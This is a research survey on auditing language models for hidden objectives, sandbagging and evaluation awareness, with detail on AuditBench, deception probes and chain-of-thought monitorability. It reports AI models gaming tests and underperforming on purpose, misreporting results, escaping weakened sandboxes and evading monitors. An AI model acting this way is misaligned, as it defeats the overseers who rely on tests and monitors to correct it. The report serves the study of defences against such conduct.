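Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to act on biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Its individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, came from a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same model to test natural language autoencoders.

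*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams did so by inspecting active SAE features, but SAEs were only one of several techniques. Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need only inputs and outputs. In user persona sampling, for example, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The idea is that training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as the assistant.

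The game shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but with four teams and several techniques, it doesn't show how much the activations contributed. Auditors also may not need internal access if they can search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents didn't need it when they could search the documents from the first stage of this model's training.

### AuditBench

Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 made-up documents that describe it. They then used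 two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). The milder method uses only examples of keeping the secret, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalises examples of confessing.

This second stage matters because many of the models would otherwise have revealed their hidden behaviour. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before KTO and about 2% after it. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

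The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under audit, and in most configurations it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations. The table gives average success rates for some of these configurations. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues. In text completion, the model continues a passage that is not formatted as a chat. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

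| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

The tools that use activations were an SAE, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to activations from an earlier layer to see which words score highest. How much these tools helped depended on how the model was trained. For models trained on documents and with the milder method against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then with KTO, for which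 no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

An average can hide cases where a tool makes a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles, but also in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped. Scaffolded persona sampling worked because the model often claimed to work at Anthropic when writing as the user, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

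### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three reasons for it.

One is that the agent often fails to use a tool. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it automates the use of these tools.

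A noisy tool can also distract the agent from better methods. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent wasted time investigating these admissions. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests models in long conversations, the agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. After reading the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

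Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to infer the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant to someone who knows about the cheating. The agent had not been told about it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

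A more capable agent might narrow this gap. Until then, a tool's output may look more useful to a researcher who already knows the hidden behaviour than to an auditor trying to find it.

### Getting a model to reveal what it knows

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether auditors could uncover a model's secret knowledge rather than its habits. They trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, as in the Taboo game that Karvonen and colleagues used to demonstrate activation oracles. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. The third gives advice that assumes the user is female (male in another version) but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that was told in advance what kind of secret to look for, so its task was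 easier than the one in AuditBench.

Prefilling the response with words such as "My secret is:" was among the most effective techniques in all three settings. The logit lens and SAEs also consistently helped the auditor, though less than prefilling did. In selected examples, the gender model refused to answer while its middle layers showed strong signals for words associated with women. Karvonen and colleagues later reported that their activation oracle outperformed the earlier internal methods on all the secret-keeping tasks.

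Cywiński and colleagues argue that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it, so an auditor should be able to extract it from the activations. They may well be right, but the auditor still has to find the right layer and interpret its activations. Prefilling the start of the model's reply avoids both problems because the model itself puts the information into words, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow prefilling.

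Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead train models to describe their own behaviour. They start with a model M and make hundreds of variants, each with a weight change Δᵢ that plants a known behaviour. They train a single small weight change A, the adapter, so that M + Δᵢ + A correctly describes behaviour i for every variant. A further round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones. An auditor can add A to a new variant of M and ask it about its behaviour.

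An agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point. The adapter also produces many false positives, because it tends to report behaviours from its training data in models that don't have them. AuditBench does not penalise these much, since the agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

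### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

A real auditor does not know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included innocent models, unlike Marks and colleagues' game. Sandbagging means concealing a capability by deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditors received five models and had to decide which of them did this:

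- Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on most tests unless the prompt contained a password.
- Oak, another version of Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed only on computer security challenges.
- Baobab, Maple and Yew were innocent, but Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified only Oak correctly. They wrongly cleared Cedar and suspected all three models with no planted behaviour. Prompts that improved a model's score were poor evidence, because they often helped the models with no planted behaviour just as much.

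The deception probes, which followed the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, had given Cedar high scores on many of the tests. The auditors would have done somewhat better had they relied on the probes, but they had good reasons not to. Double negatives caused false alarms on Baobab and Oak, as the trainers had intended. Maple also looked deceptive when the auditors compared its scores with those on a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the probe's scores did not rise when the auditors told the model to do badly, so they rightly disregarded the probe. Analysis after the game confirmed that it could not distinguish Oak's underperformance from its full performance.

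Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had active features for programming errors, hedging and refusals, which might have raised suspicion. However, the most active feature on the original Llama 3.3 70B during the tests was labelled as refusing an unethical request, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor might have mistaken this for a sign of planted behaviour too.

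In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar improved greatly, so they identified it correctly, and they also cleared Maple. But they became less suspicious of Oak and finished with two correct answers out of five. They had no time to try the method on the security challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The method can also mislead, since it raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers can remove this kind of underperformance more reliably than they can detect it.

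This method and introspection adapters both need access to the weights, but the evidence they produce is behavioural. When Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to Cedar and Oak, 33.0% of the responses mentioned some form of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not underperform. The adapter did not correctly identify what either model was doing.

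One team of auditors and a handful of models cannot establish how often any of these methods works. Cedar may also be an unusual target for a probe. Its trainers taught it directly to imitate a weaker model, so it might not represent itself as underperforming. A model that underperformed deliberately might be easier to detect from its activations.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The strongest result for internal access comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on a narrow topic, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and computed, for each of the first five token positions j,

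δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

at the middle layer. The passages had nothing to do with the topic, yet the average difference often revealed it. For a model trained on baking documents, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Adding it to the activations made the model write about baking in response to unrelated requests.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the results managed this for 39%. Both did worse on specific details, where the agent with the results got a high grade for 30% of the models and the agent without them for 1%.

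Minder and colleagues suspected that the difference was a form of overfitting. Since every training example was about the same topic, a model could improve its predictions by always favouring that topic. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's value along δ̄ with the original model's value. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. Adding as much unrelated text as topic text to the training data mostly removed the trace, and the agents no longer did well. But in one small Llama model, even a little unrelated text also weakened the false beliefs that the training was supposed to plant.

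### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

These results suggest that blind audits might overstate what internal methods can do, because a developer's usual training covers many topics and would not leave such a uniform trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace from ordinary chat training.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects auditing. They trained 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The internal methods still varied greatly in how well they worked, and no training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to audit. However, models were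 often harder to read when the quirk came from changes to the developer's own training data rather than from extra training afterwards. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder still.

Some of the audits above took precautions that reduce the risk of a result depending on one kind of training. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret word or the user's gender, and internal methods still helped. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training because they did not know which version would best resemble a future model with a real problem. But every behaviour in these audits was still planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of model behaviour, accordingly treats it as unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

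Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models to approximate the natural case, in which a model has had a behaviour all along. They treated the planted behaviour as part of the original model and trained the adapter on variants of that model. The adapter reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Auditors may therefore find it harder to detect a behaviour that was always present than one that distinguishes a model from a known original.

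If planted behaviours are unusually easy to read from activations, this mainly affects results that favour internal methods. Where prompting still does better, as in AuditBench, the case for prompting looks stronger. But narrow training can also make planted behaviours easier to find by prompting. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80% of the AuditBench models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document resembles their training.

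### Comparing the results

| Audit | Reading or changing activations | Prompts and outputs | Training data or further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | SAE features helped teams find it | Contribution not separated from that of SAEs | In later agent audits, searching the first-stage documents was enough |
| AuditBench | Helped on easier models, hurt on harder ones | Best scaffolded tool: 58.0% | Introspection adapter: 59% |
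| Secret knowledge | Helped in all three settings | Prefilling did better | Not compared |
| Narrow fine-tuning | 91% with activation differences | 39% with 50 prompts | Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the advantage |
| Underperformance | Probes flagged Cedar but raised false alarms | Missed Cedar and suspected innocent models | One training example exposed Cedar |

Internal access most clearly outperformed prompting when auditors could compare a model with its original version. But the prompting agent in that comparison had no scaffolding. Scaffolding raised success by 16 to 23 points in AuditBench, so a better prompting method might have narrowed the gap. Prompting did at least as well as internal access when a model would disclose its secret outside its usual role as the assistant. Prompting did badly on the model Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model.

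Auditors can quickly identify a planted behaviour from training data that describes it, but the data does not always describe it. The secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' Taboo models never appears in the models' training data. Shenoy and colleagues also tested models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data was either harmless or encrypted. Their adapter revealed the harmful compliance at least once in seven of nine models, but never mentioned the cipher.

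### From a behaviour to an internal variable

An auditor can find a hidden behaviour without establishing which internal variable produces it. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent saw SAE features for AI governance, asked the model about that topic, and found its bias in the answers. Those features might represent only the topic. To show that one of them represents opposition to AI regulation, a researcher would have to check that it distinguishes opposition from support, and that changing it changes the model's opinions on AI regulation but not on other laws.

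Minder and colleagues intervened on the direction they found in the first few tokens of unrelated text, and showed that it affects how well the model predicts its fine-tuning data. This makes the direction a good candidate for representing a general readiness to write about baking. The experiment does not show where the model stores a false belief about oven temperature, or what the model uses when someone asks for a recipe.

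The hidden-objective model raises the same problem on a larger scale. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, a replica of it reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never the aim of getting high scores from reward models. The model might have one variable for what reward models score highly, or dozens of separate habits with a common origin. A researcher could look for a direction using only the bias towards adding chocolate to recipes, remove it, and measure the other biases. If they all weakened while unrelated behaviour stayed the same, that would be evidence for a shared variable. If only the recipe bias disappeared, the direction would be specific to recipes, and the researcher would still need to look elsewhere for the general aim.

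## What audits of deployed models have found inside

Findings about a released model can't be checked against a known answer, as they can in a blind audit. A developer who claims to have found an internal variable in a released model therefore needs other evidence.

Most of the published evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It sometimes appears in the model's text. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was taking a test. An auditor can count explicit statements of awareness without seeing activations, but awareness that a model leaves out of its text is harder to detect. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

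### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment on whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four of these ten had become more active on tests of misconduct as training went on. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. For one, the researchers took the activations at the end of a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracted those for a sentence about an AI talking to a user.

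They then suppressed one direction at a time by steering the model the opposite way at every token. The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, which give a model a chance to do something unethical and apparently get away with it. In one prompt, the model has been leaking company techniques to students, a compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a log. The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

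| Test | Sonnet 4.5: stated awareness | Sonnet 4.5: misconduct | Sonnet 4.5 with a direction suppressed: misconduct | Sonnet 4: misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Misconduct stayed at zero for some directions and rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misconduct. The size of the push alone therefore does not explain the misconduct. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same size.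 They also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect that kept the text coherent, so the figure of 8–9% is evidence of an effect but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

In the compliance-scan scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. It deleted them when researchers suppressed one direction. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not discuss whether it should delete the files. The unsteered model usually does discuss such choices when it misbehaves, so the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. A direction might also combine test recognition with ethical caution. The researchers think this unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

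Steering can show that a direction can affect a model's behaviour, but not that it ordinarily does. To test whether it does, the researchers took ten responses to each honeypot prompt from an earlier snapshot of the model, because too few of the final version's responses lacked stated awareness. Among responses without stated awareness, the four features that had grown during training predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. They predicted it even less well when the researchers measured them on the prompts alone. At best, the features explain a small part of why the model behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

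Suppression also affected the earlier snapshot more, in some cases raising its rate of misconduct above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that test recognition probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the rest was independent of it. The model need not be scheming for test recognition to have this effect, because recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

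The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 prompts in longer automated audits. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing aims of its own.

### Checking the readings of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. NLAs describe activations in words but often get details wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested.

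Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are good corroboration because they exist independently of the NLA, but retraining the model without them would have tested the cause more directly.

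In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for 92 that was active on the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph supports their account of the arithmetic but does not test their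 interpretation of the references to deception.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no training file or sum against which to check their measure of evaluation awareness, so they changed things that should make the model more or less likely to think it was in a test, and checked whether the measure changed accordingly. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an NLA description for each token. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

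That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78,

or 78%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The comparison with real use is more informative. The measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Among 16 evaluations, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of these ten the model never stated any awareness. Still, 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

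In the second check, steering the activations towards a direction for being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. One chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

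Together, the checks are good evidence that the measure tracks something about how test-like a situation seems to the model. But it might reflect recognition of a familiar kind of problem more than a belief that a test is under way. On a well-known programming benchmark, for instance, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, and a model could notice that a problem looks like a benchmark question without concluding that someone is testing it. The researchers reduced this problem by designing the judge to ignore descriptions that covered only a task's format or subject.

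In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measure also detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. One reason is that the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions for tokens right beside the model's statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

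They also acknowledge that an auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because a model answering a follow-up question can draw new inferences from the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. They did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear how much reading the activations added beyond asking the model.

These checks don't test whether awareness of being tested changed the model's conduct. The system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misconduct in automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist with misuse in real use than in tests, or wondering about a test may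 be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder about tests when it encounters misuse in real use. The NLA results are weak evidence against the second explanation, because measured awareness was also low on real traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, but the measure can miss awareness the model states openly.

### Later Claude models

The evidence from later models consists mostly of readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it, although the model's text contained no such reasoning. An auditor could see from the script alone that the variable was false, but could not check the suggested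 motive against the text.

hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises the Mythos Preview card's wider measurements. Internal analysis found that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Classified by turn, the results were:

| Awareness detected | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear from the activations | 9.4% |
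| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear turns, the model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the internal analysis detected it in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of turns). Stated awareness is the nearest thing to a known answer, so this low detection rate suggests that the internal figure of 6.5% may be too low. It could also be too high if some of those detections are false alarms.

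Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Teaching a model which actions are wrong would not help prevent such actions if the model already represents them as wrong.

Anthropic has since published a measure of how often awareness of being tested influences what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5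 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

These figures reflect a judge's interpretation of how readings are connected to choices, so they don't establish that the awareness caused the choices. To test this, a researcher could suppress the awareness in transcripts with high scores and see whether the model chooses differently. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card contains little about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

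Other results suggest that awareness of being tested does not fully explain good conduct. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also had a higher awareness score, which may explain part of this difference. Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1, yet its rate was only 3.3%. However, the awareness scores come from different transcripts, so the models' awareness in the sandbox could have differed more than the scores suggest.

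### Astra and the limits of visible reasoning

Developers use other models to check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misconduct. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI's September 2026 *Safety overview* reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease substantial.

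Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

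The decrease affects how to interpret OpenAI's other results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra did the coding work of OpenAI's employees and received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. The judges decided what to flag by reading the chain of thought, so Astra may have misbehaved less, or it may have misbehaved as often but revealed less of it in the text. The second explanation could account for the whole difference only if the share of misconduct the judges caught was less than half as large for Astra as for Sol, for example 38% instead of 80%. That would be a very large drop, but a smaller one could account for part of the difference.

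Tests based on the model's actions do not have this problem. In one test, a second model refused permission for a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, the model could cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking the test's infrastructure. Sol did this in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved, unless Astra recognised that it was being tested.

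OpenAI's evidence on that question also comes from the chain of thought. The card measures "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised this part of the card to emphasise that the measure covers only what the model writes. A model that writes less in its chain of thought could score lower even if it reasons about graders just as much.

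OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. They could examine activations, but a model that can control its written reasoning may also affect its activations. A probe trained on Sol would also need retesting on Astra. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning the network passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention this. If the report is correct, more of Astra's reasoning may take place in activations that never become text, and monitors that read only text would miss it.

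### Who can check the claims

| Claim | Type of evidence | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves better partly because it recognises tests | Reading and intervention | Stated awareness and conduct |
| Opus 4.6 recognises tests without stating it | Reading, supported by interventions | The method, on open models |
| Mythos Preview suspects a test in about 29% of transcripts | Reading | Stated awareness |
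| Mythos 5 registers that some of its actions are transgressive | Reading | The actions |
| Awareness shapes choices in 32% to 43% of transcripts, from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 | Reading | Stated awareness and conduct |
| Astra is less prone to serious misconduct than Sol | Chain of thought and actions | The actions |

Only Anthropic can give outsiders the access they would need to repeat any of the internal measurements on a Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test whether the method works in general, but not whether its readings of Opus 4.6 were correct.

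Outside organisations test Anthropic's models before release. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2. But Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Findings about a model's internals could also differ between versions, since suppressing test recognition had a much larger effect on one snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than on another. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, says that the card's evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

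Developers also choose what to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present cases in which a second method supported the NLA, but do not report how many readings failed such a check, so readers cannot estimate how often a new reading is likely to be right. Leaving out results can be reasonable, however. Anthropic did not report full results on blackmail and similar scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Simon Willison quotes its explanation. The model often stated that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so, which would have made the results unrepresentative of real situations.

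Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". In its card for Mythos 5.1 the following month, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so its assessment changed because of evidence about models' behaviour.

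## How claims are documented and what standards have been proposed

Checking or reusing a claim about an internal variable depends on what its authors wrote down. Papers usually report how accurate a probe was or how much a patch changed the output. They less often state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the result to support the authors' interpretation over its rivals. Two surveys from 2026 examined this problem, and several researchers have proposed forms that would make authors document more.

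### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, asked four questions about each of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly, none with a stated basis |
| Does the main text state its identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
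| Does the paper run a test that could show the claim to be false? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a performance measure as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Suppose a paper reports that patching an attention head restores 80% of the logit difference, and concludes that the head normally supplies the right name. The measurement may be correct, but the conclusion holds only if the patch did not work through a normally dormant route. A paper that reports only the 80% would count as a "yes" on the last question. Both papers that avoided this problem were critiques of existing methods.

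One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not show how common these omissions are. They therefore had two people independently code a larger sample of 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section on assumptions. However, the coders saw only the titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Such a section would be in the main text, so they could hardly have found one. The larger sample is evidence about what abstracts mention and adds little to the finding about full papers.

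The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed 57% of the time, when chance alone would have given about 42%. Kappa was therefore 0.15/0.58, or 0.26. When another coder repeated the exercise, kappa with the agreed codes was only 0.08.

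Lin and Liu argue that the coders' disagreement strengthens their case, because it suggests that papers do not state assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. But the instructions may also have been unclear, since the coders disagreed about whether ordinary remarks on limitations counted as partial disclosure. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a performance measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six SAE papers did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published critiques of patching have made its users more careful.

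### The wording of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues looked at wording instead of missing sections. Their pilot study, which covered 186 claims from 50 papers, placed both the method behind each claim and the language of the claim on Pearl's ladder, from rung 1 (association) to rung 3 (counterfactual). The gap for a claim is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung).

A probe provides rung-1 evidence. The codebook puts the word "encodes" on rung 3, so the claim "the model encodes plurality" has a gap of 2 if the only evidence is a probe. Patching provides rung-2 evidence. Calling the patched components "the circuit" is a rung-3 claim because it suggests that there is no other circuit, so it has a gap of 1 if the only evidence is patching.

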